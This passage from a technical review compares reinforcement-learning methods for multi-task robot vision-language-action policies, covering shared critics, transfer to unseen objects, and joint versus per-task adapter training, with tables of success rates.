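| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more completed per hour after two |
| Diverse laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | More than twice as many completed per hour; about half the failures |
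| Double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections, in one round | More than twice as many completed per hour; about half the failures |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Output per hour dipped after the first round, then doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the diverse laundry, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, its success rate reached 97%.

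The experiments don't isolate how much of this depends on the critic having learned from many tasks. Amin and colleagues compare RECAP with other ways of using the same critic's advantages on the shirts, and RECAP does much better. They also report that a policy pre-trained with advantage labels does better after fine-tuning on demonstrations than one pre-trained without them. Neither comparison includes a critic trained only on the target task, so the benefit could come from the labels or from having a decent critic, with other tasks adding little.

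### No exchange rate between tasks

The tasks in RECAP's pre-training share a reward template, a notion of progress, and a "positive" label. Progress is defined as the share of the allotted time still to go, but the critic's value also responds to mistakes. It falls when the robot's arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has just folded, and when the robot opens a fridge and tips over the water filter inside. The "positive" label is a single input used to request better-than-usual actions on any task.

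What they lack is a common scale on which one task could be traded against another. Suppose somebody decided that coffee matters ten times as much as laundry, and multiplied every reward in the espresso task by ten. The rescaling by task would cancel this at once. Even without the rescaling, nothing would change for the policy. All the espresso advantages would be ten times as large, and so would the threshold, since it sits wherever it must to let 40% of the actions through. For any positive k,

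k · A > k · ε exactly when A > ε

so the same actions would get the same labels. The policy's training data would be identical, and the policy could not learn from the labels that coffee matters more. RECAP grades every task on its own curve. A task can still get more weight in training by contributing more data, but that affects how well the policy learns the task, and does not teach it to prefer the task.

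The "positive" label is always on, but it doesn't give the robot a common aim, because "better than usual" has no content until the instruction specifies the task. The threshold also varies between tasks, and for T-shirts only the top tenth of actions pass. Because every task penalises time, though, the network may have learned to associate "positive" with brisk movement in general. Researchers could test this by switching the label from negative to positive under many different instructions and checking whether the movements change in the same way each time. Even if they do, brisk movement would be a weak candidate for a drive shared across tasks.

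### Comparing attempts with each other

RL doesn't need a critic at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, came to robotics from language models, where it compares several answers to the same question. *TGRPO* (2025) applied it to a VLA. For a robot, the policy makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

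Suppose a policy attempts a task eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If six attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure. If only two succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical, so comparing them provides no learning signal.

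The group average serves the same purpose as the critic's prediction in RECAP, but it is less fine-grained because every movement in an attempt gets the same score. The method also needs fresh attempts from the current policy, so *ExToken* (2026) classifies it as online RL. It classifies RECAP, which learns from stored data, as offline RL.

GRPO doesn't put rewards from different tasks on a common scale either. Multiplying all the rewards in one task by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO also has no critic network that could hold a common measure of value, so whatever the tasks share has to be in the policy's own weights. Some developers prefer to avoid sharing there too. *Z-1* (2026) runs GRPO separately for each task to keep one task's updates from interfering with another's.

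*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used another critic-free method to train policies on fleets of up to 96 robots. When an attempt fails, the method takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar stretches. The policy then trains on those stretches more often. On a multi-stage phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with the full fleet. The method gives fairly specific credit assignment, focused on the moments where attempts go wrong, without predicting value.

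### Progress as distance to a goal

Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, go the other way and give the critic more shared structure than RECAP does. Their critic is a small network attached to the VLA. It takes the VLA's internal activity for the current scene and for a goal scene, and maps each to a point described by 32 numbers. The value is minus the distance between the points:

V = −‖z_now − z_goal‖

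One such network serves all the tasks in a training run. It is trained to keep its values consistent from one action chunk to the next and to make the distance match the number of chunks left in the attempt. Another training term pulls successful end states of the same task together and pushes them away from failed end states and the end states of other tasks. After a failed attempt, training measures progress towards a stored average of that task's past successes.

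The advantage of a chunk is −1 + V(after) − V(before). A robot that was 12 chunks from the goal and is now 11 away gets −1 − 11 + 12 = 0, because it made the expected progress. If it is now 10 away, it gets +1, and if it dropped something and is now 15 away, it gets −4. Qing and colleagues show this in a task of putting blocks into a bucket, where the value falls sharply as a red block slips from the gripper, then rises as the robot recovers. In simulation, they add this advantage to GRPO's, so each chunk gets its own score as well as its share of the group result.

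On LIBERO, this raised average success to 99.1%, against 97.1% for GRPO alone with the same starting model and training budget. A version that predicted progress directly as a number, without the geometry, reached 96.5%. It should be compared with the distance-based critic without the term that separates goals, which reached 98.1%. These gaps are small, the success rates are all close to 100%, and several comparisons rest on a single training run. On four two-armed tasks in another simulator, where there was more room for improvement, the average was 92%, against 79% for GRPO.

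PF-RL is a useful test case because it measures every task in a common unit. Its training doesn't rescale each task by length, so a distance of 10 is meant to mean ten chunks to go whether the robot is stacking plates or arranging flowers. The critic's distances can therefore be compared across tasks, but this doesn't establish how much progress on one task is worth relative to another, which RECAP also leaves open. If the critic puts the plates 10 chunks from done and the flowers 20, that doesn't make the plates the better choice. Only the instruction, and the goal that goes with it, determines which distance counts. The training even deliberately pushes the goals of different tasks apart.

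### How far one critic can stretch

In its weak sense, the claim that one critic scores all the tasks is true of RECAP's pre-training, but not after the specialists split off. The critic can stay shared for longer. *SOP* (2026), from the robot company AgiBot, used a fleet of ten robots to train a single policy jointly on grocery restocking, laundry and box assembly. Its version of RECAP conditions both the policy and the critic on the instruction and shares them across all the tasks. The thresholds still differ by task, and the designers fix the balance between tasks by giving each an equal share of the training data.

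*SOP* tested whether sharing hurt performance by comparing the shared version with single-task RECAP on two restocking jobs, with 50 trials each. At an open cooler, the success rate was 80% for the shared version and 86% for the single-task one. At a freezer, it was 75% for both. With so few trials, the six-point gap could easily be chance. Sharing seems to have done little harm, but there is no sign that it helped. RECAP also works one task at a time, so training a common critic is a design choice.

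There are hints that a shared critic is less accurate when the tasks vary a lot. *SOP* also tested a method without a critic, in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and the policy learns from the correction. This method beat RECAP by the widest margin on the groceries, which include more than 500 kinds of object. *SOP* attributes this to the difficulty of learning an accurate value function with such broad coverage. That may be right, but the critic in this experiment stayed fixed while the policy kept learning, which would have put RECAP at a disadvantage anyway.

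The stronger version of the claim is that the critic has learned something about progress that carries over between tasks. The best evidence comes from Qing and colleagues, who trained their critic on nine tasks from a LIBERO suite and then used it to help the policy improve on the tenth. The policy adapted better than it did with a critic that predicted progress directly as a number. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the critic could rank actions on a task it had never seen, because it took its goal for the tenth task from the policy's early successes there and kept learning as the policy improved. Both critics had also trained on the other nine tasks, so the comparison supports one design over the other but doesn't measure how much those tasks contributed. Some carry-over seems likely because the tasks have much in common physically, but its size is unknown.

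## What happens when one policy is trained on many tasks at once?

The joint objective J includes only the tasks in the training mix. If a robot also gets better at tasks outside the mix, it has learned something that transfers to them, and the pattern of improvement is a clue to what it learned.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave an early reason to expect some carry-over. In simulation, the researchers trained two copies of a VLA called OpenVLA to take a named object from a table and put it in a receptacle. One copy learned by imitating a motion-planning program, and the other by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL method that uses a critic's advantages to change the policy in small, capped steps. The two copies did about equally well on the objects and tables they had trained with. On new objects and tables, the RL copy did 42.6% better,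 even though the imitation copy had enough demonstrations for its performance to level off (about 16,000).

Through trial and error, the RL copy had encountered a wider range of positions and gripper angles, including those in failed grasps. It could try again after a miss, while the imitating copy tended to carry on without retrying. Liu and colleagues suggest that RL teaches a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. But they used one fixed mix of training situations, so they couldn't tell how much variety the effect needs.

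### From 1 to 144 picking tasks

Korniak and colleagues trained π0.5 on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks in MolmoSpaces, a simulator of household scenes. They instructed the policy to pick up a named object, and counted each pairing of an object with a scene as one task. Each run had as many objects as scenes per object, so the largest had 12 objects in 12 scenes each. The 4-task run had only boxes and spatulas. The 16-task run added cups and tissue paper, the 64-task run added ladles, pots, spoons and boilers, and the 144-task run added mugs, soap dispensers, salt and pepper shakers, and fruit and vegetables.

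Each larger set contains the smaller ones. The base model succeeds in about 30% of attempts on every set, which keeps a larger set from looking better just because its tasks are easier. Training alternated between collecting 20 attempts per task and updating the networks, usually for ten rounds. The critic-based methods got 15 rounds on the largest set, for a total of 43,200 attempts.

Korniak and colleagues then tested each policy on its own training tasks, on its training objects in eight new scenes each, and on six objects that appear in no training set. The new objects were an atomizer, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a remote control and a wine bottle. They ran everything three times with different random seeds.

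### Three ways to learn from the attempts

Filtered supervised fine-tuning (FSFT) trains the whole VLA on its own successful attempts and discards the failures.

Best-of-N sampling (BoN) trains only a critic. At each decision, the frozen policy proposes 32 action chunks and the critic picks one. The critic is a fairly small network that takes in π0.5's internal representation of the images and instruction, the robot's joint positions, and a candidate action chunk. As in RECAP, the reward is −1 per time step until the robot succeeds, but BoN discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step. A robot that will never succeed therefore has a value of −200 on any task, and one 60 steps from success has a value of about −52.

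To train the critic, Korniak and colleagues used temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the critic's own later predictions help to correct its earlier ones:

target for a chunk = discounted rewards during the chunk + γ^H · V(situation afterwards)

H is the number of steps in the chunk and γ is 0.995. RECAP's critic, by contrast, learns from the actual return that followed in each attempt.

BoN can improve behaviour only if the policy sometimes proposes something good. Suppose 30% of its proposals at the decisive moment would lead to a secure grasp, and the critic always recognises a good one. With eight independent proposals, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. In practice, eight proposals worked nearly as well as 32 and took less than half the time per decision.

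Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO) uses the critic to train the policy. For a situation in the stored data, the policy generates 32 candidate chunks, and the critic scores them without the robot trying any. As in GRPO, each candidate's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If four candidates score −40, −44, −50 and −66, the average is −50 and the advantages are +10, +6, 0 and −16. Training then makes the sequences of denoising steps that produced good candidates more likely and those that produced bad ones less likely. Korniak and colleagues applied this only to the action expert and mixed in some imitation of successes. In the final tests the policy acts without the critic, so any gains are in the policy's own weights.

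*OGPO* (2026), which introduced the method, reports that the policy's actions stay varied during training, mostly in directions that barely change the critic's score. So the method seems to leave the policy fairly free to vary among actions with similar scores, and it doesn't obviously push the policy towards a single outcome.

### What more tasks add

All three methods improved on the training tasks. In the multi-task runs, OGPO finished 43 to 50 percentage points ahead of FSFT, and BoN finished 15 to 21 points ahead of FSFT.

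Whether RL helped or hurt on tasks outside the training set depended on the number of training tasks. After training on a single task, performance on unseen objects fell below the base model's, and performance in unseen scenes rose modestly at best. With enough tasks, both critic-based methods moved from losses to gains. The largest gains were 58 points in unseen scenes, from about 30% success to nearly 90%, and 39 points on unseen objects, from about 30% to nearly 70%. FSFT gained much less, and among unseen objects it improved substantially only on bowls.

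The usual word for these losses, "forgetting", doesn't fit BoN because its policy never changes. Choosing at random among the policy's proposals would match the base model's performance, so if BoN does worse than that on a new object, its critic must be choosing worse than chance there. A critic with narrow experience can therefore lower performance, and removing it would restore the original behaviour.

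The type of variety matters as well as the amount. In a separate experiment, Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 16 scenes of a single object, a box, or on up to eight objects with one scene each. Adding scenes raised BoN's success with boxes in new scenes by 36.5 points, but the gain didn't transfer to other objects. Adding objects improved success on unseen objects, where BoN was below the base model after training on one or four objects and above it after eight. When both sets had eight tasks, training on more objects gave 9.4 points higher success on unseen objects, and training on more scenes gave 6.6 points higher success in unseen scenes.

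On average, policies trained on many tasks did slightly worse on their training tasks than policies trained on a single task did on theirs. The single-task average covers only four tasks, two with boxes and two with spatulas, so it isn't directly comparable with the averages for the larger sets. However, one BoN run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer gradient steps than 16 separate runs to reach a similar improvement, with the same amount of robot data.

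### Wine bottles and LIBERO

One failure is not visible in the averages. The 144-task set was the first to include soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, which are roughly bottle-shaped. The table shows success rates on two unseen objects before and after that addition.

| Unseen object | Method | 64 tasks | 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomizer | BoN | 29% | 42% |
| Atomizer | OGPO | 42% | 58% |
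| Wine bottle | BoN | 24% | 44% |
| Wine bottle | OGPO | 9% | 12% |

OGPO and FSFT both did better than BoN on atomizers but far worse on wine bottles, where they also fell well below the base model. Unlike BoN, both methods change the policy, so training most likely moved it away from movements that used to work on wine bottles. With BoN, the policy still proposed those movements, and a critic trained on similar shapes could pick them out.

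The transfer also disappeared on LIBERO, where Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks and tested FSFT and BoN on 25 others. Neither method improved on the held-out tasks at any scale. FSFT got substantially worse, while BoN lost very little. With 64 training tasks, BoN barely beat the base model even on those tasks. Korniak and colleagues point out that the held-out LIBERO tasks often involve different layouts, movements and goals from the training ones, whereas every MolmoSpaces task is to pick something up.

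*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) did find transfer on LIBERO, under easier conditions. It trained on nine of the ten tasks in a suite and tested on the tenth, repeating this for three held-out tasks in each of three suites. In the suite where the tasks differ only in where the bowl starts, RL raised success on one held-out task from 43.3% to 71.8%. In the suite where the goals differ, the gains were only 5 to 15 percentage points. Further imitation training on the nine tasks often reduced success on the tenth to zero. However, the base model had already seen one demonstration of every task in the suite, so RL on the nine tasks may have strengthened a weak skill the model already had.

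### Does the transfer need a critic?

Korniak and colleagues conclude that learning a critic is the key to generalisation. That is a reasonable reading of their experiments, but FSFT differs from the other methods in two other ways.

One difference is that FSFT trained the whole VLA, while OGPO trained only the action expert. When Korniak and colleagues restricted FSFT to the action expert on the 64-task set, its drop in performance on unseen objects shrank from 10.6 points to 2.2. Much of the forgetting therefore came from changing the whole network. But the restricted version still didn't improve on unseen objects, so this difference doesn't explain the critic-based methods' gains.

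The other difference is that FSFT never learns from failures, while both critics do. This may matter more, because RL can also produce transfer without a critic. *SimpleVLA-RL* used GRPO, which has no critic but learns from both failures and successes. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO, which has a critic, on 25 simulated pick-and-place tasks. On tests with unfamiliar visual conditions, instructions and positions, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 39% to 75% with GRPO and to 82% with PPO.

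A critic therefore seems to be a good way to get this kind of transfer, but probably not the only way. If similar transfer can happen without a critic, transfer alone is weak evidence that the policy has a common measure of value, for which a shared critic is one of the more tempting candidates.

### Building one critic for many tasks

BoN's gains on unseen objects provide direct evidence, missing from earlier experiments, that a critic can rank actions correctly on tasks absent from its training data. The policy was frozen and the critic had no data on those objects, so better rankings are the only available explanation.

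However, the critic's earlier training seems to save little practice later. Korniak and colleagues took a critic trained on 64 tasks and kept training it on new scenes and objects, while training a second critic on them from scratch. The first critic began well ahead, but the second caught up after one more round of attempts and did better from then on. The researchers suggest that the first critic may have lost some of its ability to learn, but they did not test this.

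They also compared ways of building the critic, using BoN on four LIBERO tasks and eight MolmoSpaces tasks. Critics that predicted a single number and were trained with TD learning gave the best and most consistent results. Distributional critics, which, like RECAP's, spread probabilities over bins of possible returns, performed poorly on several tasks at once. Korniak and colleagues hypothesize that the returns are distributed too differently from task to task. For example, if one task usually took 20 to 40 steps and another took 150 to 300, their reward would give returns between about −19 and −36 for the first task and between about −106 and −156 for the second. A single set of bins would have to cover both ranges, and each task would use only a small part of it.

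The problem doesn't seem to be inherent to distributional critics. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found that critics that predicted a distribution made multi-task learning more stable across 283 simulated control tasks, including humanoid movement, object manipulation and Atari games. But they first divided each task's rewards by the highest return achieved on that task so far, so every task used a similar range. RECAP also rescales by task. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) also used a distributional value method. It trained one policy on eight real tasks with 16 two-armed robots and reached an average success rate of 95%. Scaling could plausibly explain the disagreement, but the systems differ in so many other ways that it is hard to be confident.

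If scaling is the reason, then a distributional critic works across tasks when it scores each task relative to the best result on that task. As in RECAP, such scores don't determine how much a gain on one task matters compared with a gain on another. Korniak and colleagues' best critic does use a common unit, discounted time until success, but its scores, like the distances in PF-RL, are used only to compare ways of carrying out the current instruction.

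*SeeQ* (2026) shortens the critic's horizon further. TD learning becomes unreliable over long tasks, so *SeeQ* trains one critic for many tasks to predict value at the level of the current subtask. Used with best-of-N selection, this critic improved generalist policies on four real-world tasks with two-armed robots, some with many stages. A shared critic can therefore be useful without predicting value through to the end of the current task, let alone into the next one.

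### When tasks interfere

Training on more tasks does not always help. In *DyGRO-VLA*, Lin, Qing and colleagues (2026) applied Soft Actor-Critic, a standard critic-based method, to LIBERO. The average success rate improved only marginally with ten tasks and fell sharply with 20. They also compared the network's internal activity before and after RL on a single task. Activity for related tasks overlapped before training, but afterwards the activity for the trained task formed an isolated cluster. Training on one suite also steadily reduced performance on another.

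To solve this, they froze the VLA and added a set of small networks that correct its actions, with a router that identifies the task and chooses which corrections to combine. This reached 97.1% on LIBERO, 4.4 points above the base model. The resulting policy is about as close to a bundle of services as a single trained system can get, because the shared VLA learns nothing from reward and the tasks are divided among the parts that do.

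Zang and colleagues show that such a division isn't necessary. They used GRPO to train one model on all 130 LIBERO tasks together, and its average success rate rose from 42% to 98%. On the suite of ten long tasks, it rose from 12% to 94%. These results are on the training tasks, so they don't measure transfer, but they show that one policy can learn 130 tasks by RL without training on some tasks ruining performance on others. The collapse that Lin and colleagues saw may have more to do with Soft Actor-Critic, which learns from stored attempts by earlier versions of the policy. Zang and colleagues describe stable training of VLAs with such methods as an open problem. OGPO also learns from stored attempts, but it worked on 144 tasks with most of the VLA frozen.

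Network size also matters. Nauman and colleagues found that as networks grew, updates that helped one task were less likely to hurt another. Single-task performance stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while multi-task performance was still rising beyond 250 million. Their joint models outperformed single-task specialists, and on a set of 20 humanoid tasks, the joint model matched the best specialists with 40 times fewer gradient updates. Unlike VLAs, these networks were trained from scratch, with a learned code for each task instead of an instruction. Still, the result suggests that the specialists' small lead in MolmoSpaces might disappear with a larger critic.

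The policy may not have to train on all the tasks at the same time. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a VLA trained by RL on one task after another often generalises better than one trained on all the tasks jointly.

### A drive to succeed, or knowledge of grasps?

The transfer in MolmoSpaces has two possible explanations. Practice on many tasks may have given the robot a general drive to succeed, which it then applied to knives and wine bottles. Or it may have taught the robot which grasps work on which shapes, knowledge the robot could reuse on any new object that was similar enough.

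On the first reading, a general drive should help with most objects the robot has some ability to handle, whether or not they resemble anything in training. On the second, knowledge of grasps should help most with objects that resemble the training objects, and this is what Korniak and colleagues found. When they trained on a single object and tested on a knife, the critic-based methods did better after practice with a spatula than after practice with a box. With OGPO, forks and knives improved substantially when the training set grew from one task to four, the point at which every run included spatulas. They levelled off by 64 tasks and didn't improve further when shakers and soap dispensers were added, although atomizers improved at exactly that step.

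A defender of the drive reading could reply that wanting to succeed only helps if you know how, so uneven gains are to be expected. The frozen policy makes this hard to sustain. Between 64 and 144 tasks, BoN's success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, while the policy's own ability to handle wine bottles stayed exactly the same. Only the critic had changed, and its new experience included bottle-like objects. (It also had more data and more rounds of training, but that should have helped with everything.)

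A new drive in the policy isn't needed to explain the transfer, since BoN leaves the policy frozen and so can't add one. One could locate the drive in the policy and critic together, but that drive would then rank grasps well for familiar shapes and badly for unfamiliar ones, as one would expect from a store of knowledge. OGPO is less clear-cut because it does change the policy and might have added something like a drive on top of the knowledge. Its results on wine bottles count somewhat against this. A policy that had become generally more determined to succeed should not have dropped to around 10% on an object that the frozen base model, with a critic's help, could handle several times as often.

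An experiment by Nauman and colleagues shows skill reuse unusually clearly. They trained a simulated robot hand to manipulate 85 shapes, each with its own task code, then froze all the weights and gave it 29 new objects. For each new object, they tried the codes for the old shapes and kept the one that worked best, using only about 300 time steps of experience. The hand in effect treated each new object as one of the old ones, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

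*SimpleVLA-RL* describes a robot that learned a new way to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, lifting it and setting it down, but after RL the robot pushed the can into place. The search for this new method took place during training, where random variation produced some pushes, the pushes earned reward, and the updates made them more common. So although we would expect a system with a goal to find new routes to the same outcome, the finished policy may have learned only that pushing works here. It would be stronger evidence of a goal if the policy switched to pushing the first time something prevented it from grasping, without further training.

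Knowledge of grasps therefore explains the MolmoSpaces results better than a general drive does. The experiments could easily have missed a narrower tendency, though, because every instruction was to pick something up. A preference for secure grasps would produce the same success rates whether it depended on the instruction (part of q in the earlier formula) or not (part of u). To distinguish the two, one could instruct the 144-task policy and the base model to push a cup aside, or to wipe the table around it, and compare how often each picks up the cup.

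## Do separately fine-tuned copies work as well as one jointly trained policy?

If practice on many tasks mainly teaches a robot which grasps work on which shapes, a developer might lose little by training a separate copy of the model for each task. The success rates fit this fairly well. Separate copies scored 2 to 6 percentage points lower than a joint policy in one simulated comparison, and 4 to 5 points higher in a comparison on real robots. The two designs differ more in how much work it takes to add a task and how easily people can test or withdraw a skill.

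### What a specialist consists of

The simplest specialist is a full copy of the base model in which training can change every weight. For π0.5, that is about 2.7 billion weights per task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. If a layer's weights form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A squeezes the layer's input down to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. With r = 32, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many.

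The corrections for all the adapted layers make up an adapter. For the 7-billion-weight VLA in *Simple Recipe Works*, a rank-32 adapter has about 100 million weights. Engineers can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on when needed, or permanently add BA to W₀.

Another option is a small controller on top of a frozen VLA. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes one for stages that need great precision, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The company first trains the VLA to compress its internal representation of the scene into a short summary, the "RL token", which keeps enough information for another network to reconstruct the original. It then freezes the VLA and trains a small policy and a small critic that take the token as input, updating both hundreds of times per second on the robot itself.

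The small policy also receives the action chunk that the VLA proposes, and training discourages it from straying far from that proposal. It therefore learns to edit the VLA's movements instead of generating new ones. Training sometimes hides the proposal to keep the policy from just copying it.

Physical Intelligence tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The most precise stages became up to three times faster. The Ethernet task needed only 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours of training. Afterwards, the median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the base model and 146 for a person operating the robot remotely. The base model was already good at the easier stages, such as picking up the screwdriver, so the controller only had to learn the hard part.

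### Joint, sequential and isolated training

*Simple Recipe Works* compares three ways of teaching a VLA five tasks by GRPO, all with rank-32 adapters. In joint training, one adapter learns all five tasks together. In sequential training, one adapter learns the tasks one after another, without returning to earlier ones. In isolated training, each task gets its own adapter, which is active only for that task. The researchers repeated this on three LIBERO suites, each time holding out five other tasks from the same suite. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

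| Suite | Tasks tested | Base model | Joint | Sequential | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Trained | 56.9 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 79.6 |
| Spatial | Held out | 51.5 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 51.5 |
| Object | Trained | 55.6 | 95.7 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| Object | Held out | 19.6 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Long-horizon | Trained | 83.0 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 88.4 |
| Long-horizon | Held out | 83.4 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 83.4 |

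On the trained tasks, joint training scored highest in every suite, but most of the improvement over the base model was possible without it. In the object suite, for example, isolated adapters gained 37 points and joint training gained 40. Sequential and isolated training differed by at most 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Joint training seems to outperform sequential training because it needs less practice. In the three settings with the widest gaps, around 5 points, sequential training caught up when given twice as many attempts on the weakest task. The splitting argument predicts this, because the best behaviour for each task doesn't depend on the others when the policy has enough capacity. The researchers didn't give the isolated adapters the same extra practice, though the argument gives no reason to expect it would help them less.

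The forgetting score is the drop in success rate on a task between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence, averaged over all tasks but the last. For sequential training, it was 0.3 points on the spatial suite, 1.0 on the object suite and −2.4 on the long-horizon suite, where earlier tasks improved slightly. For isolated training, it was necessarily zero, because training on a new task never changes the adapters for earlier tasks.

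For the same reason, training on the second task can't improve performance on the first, or on any other task. No adapter is active on held-out tasks, so the isolated design scored exactly the same as the base model on them. Sequential training raised held-out scores by 3 to 6 points. Joint training raised them by 8 points on the object suite and by little or nothing on the others.

Sequential training uses RL to train one set of weights on every task, one task at a time. Each update uses rewards from only one task, so no update can weigh one task against another. If the resulting policy is nearly as good as a jointly trained one on the trained tasks, and often better on new ones, then the benefits of sharing weights don't require the policy to learn a common scale of value.

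### Why one policy can learn tasks in a row

The low forgetting scores were surprising, because neural networks that learn tasks in sequence usually get worse at the earlier ones. *Simple Recipe Works* tested the explanation on the spatial suite by changing one component at a time.

| Sequential training on the spatial suite | Trained tasks | Forgetting | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with LoRA on the large VLA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
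| Imitation instead of RL | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

This kind of RL learns from the policy's own attempts, so it shifts probability among actions the policy already sometimes takes. Imitation can change the policy much more, because it trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions even when the policy was unlikely to take them. Large networks help because a change made for one task is less likely to disturb weights that matter for another.

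The effect of LoRA is harder to explain. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 made the corrections about as complex, on average, as those from training all the weights, but left forgetting at 0.6 points, so the simplicity of the corrections doesn't seem to explain the effect. Training all the weights changed some layers far more than others, while LoRA spread the changes more evenly. The researchers suspect that old skills are lost in the heavily altered layers.

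### Ten tasks on real arms

A study on physical robots found very different results for sequential training. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five one-arm tasks and five two-arm tasks. They used demonstrations instead of RL and updated every weight. They also trained a separate copy on each task for 4,000 steps. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing part of a task.

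| Training | One-arm average | Pressing a button | Folding a towel | Two-arm average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | 86.9 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Joint | 82.6 | 33.3 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| Sequential | 31.4 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Sequential with replay | 97.2 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse of sequential training to the variety of real-world data, and they argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting. Data variety may contribute, but they also used imitation and trained all the weights. Either change alone caused a collapse in simulation, so the training method could account for most of the difference.

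The separate copies beat the joint policy by 4 to 5 points, but their lead on the one-arm tasks comes entirely from the button task. Without it, the joint policy averages 94.9 and the copies 83.6. With one random seed and results this uneven, the one-arm comparison doesn't show which approach is better. The copies' advantage is more consistent on the two-arm tasks, where they beat the joint policy on four tasks and match it on the fifth.

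Replay fixed the forgetting. While the policy learned each new task, about a fifth of the training steps used a small store of old demonstrations. The final policy beat both the separate copies and the joint policy, which had the same 24,000 training steps.

Separate copies also miss the benefit of practice on earlier tasks. Even without replay, a policy trained on the tasks in sequence scored on average 11.6 points higher on a new one-arm task, immediately after training on it, than a separate copy trained only on that task. For two-arm tasks the difference was 6.4 points. This happened even while the policy was forgetting the earlier tasks. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the equipment, because by the end of the fifth task the sequential policy had trained for five times as long on the same arms and cameras.

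### The price of a hundred tasks

The designs differ most visibly in storage. The figures below assume a model of 7 billion weights at two bytes each, with adapters of 100 million weights.

| Design | Storage for 100 tasks | To add a task | To remove a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint policy | 14 GB | Train on old and new tasks, retest all of them | Retrain, or block the instruction |
| A full copy per task | 1,400 GB | Train and test one copy | Delete the copy |
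| An adapter per task | 34 GB | Train and test one adapter | Delete the adapter |

Retesting may matter more than storage, because disk space is cheap compared with robot time. Suppose a developer adds 20 tasks one at a time and, after each addition, tests every task whose performance could have changed. This takes 20 task tests with isolated adapters, but 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 with a single policy.

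When Zhu and colleagues trained on all ten tasks in a single sequence, alternating between one-arm and two-arm tasks, the one-arm training damaged the two-arm skills, even with the replay settings that had worked before. They think practice with one arm taught the policy to suppress the other arm's movements. To prevent this damage, they had to increase the replay and draw two-arm demonstrations twice as often as one-arm ones. They also found that a shared policy needs the same scale for its movement commands in every task, because letting the scale vary prevented reliable transfer.

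Joint training, however, can take much less computation than training separate copies, as in the 2.9-fold saving in MolmoSpaces. Specialists also make it harder to switch to a new base model. Each adapter BA is a correction to one particular W₀ and may be useless when added to different weights, so a developer with 100 adapters may have to retrain them all.

Separate copies need a router to choose which one to run. In both comparisons, the experimenters always ran the right copy, so the scores include no routing errors. If choosing the wrong copy scores zero, the one-arm specialists' average of 86.9 falls below the joint policy's 82.6 once the router is right less than about 95% of the time. That accuracy is easy to reach when the user selects each job with its own button on a screen, but harder when the request is as vague as "tidy up in here".

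Some developers give this work to a large model. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes a planning model that breaks "clean up the table" into steps and calls a tool for each. The tool could be a specialised grasping model, a VLA or the robot's own control software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents better tool coordination as one of the newer version's main advances.

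### Testing and withdrawing a skill

Separate adapters are easier to oversee than a joint policy. If the laundry adapter starts tearing shirts, an operator can delete it without changing the coffee adapter, or allow it to run only in the laundry room or only at low speed. A joint policy has no known subset of weights that an operator could delete to remove just the laundry skill. The quick remedy is to block laundry instructions, which leaves the ability in the network.

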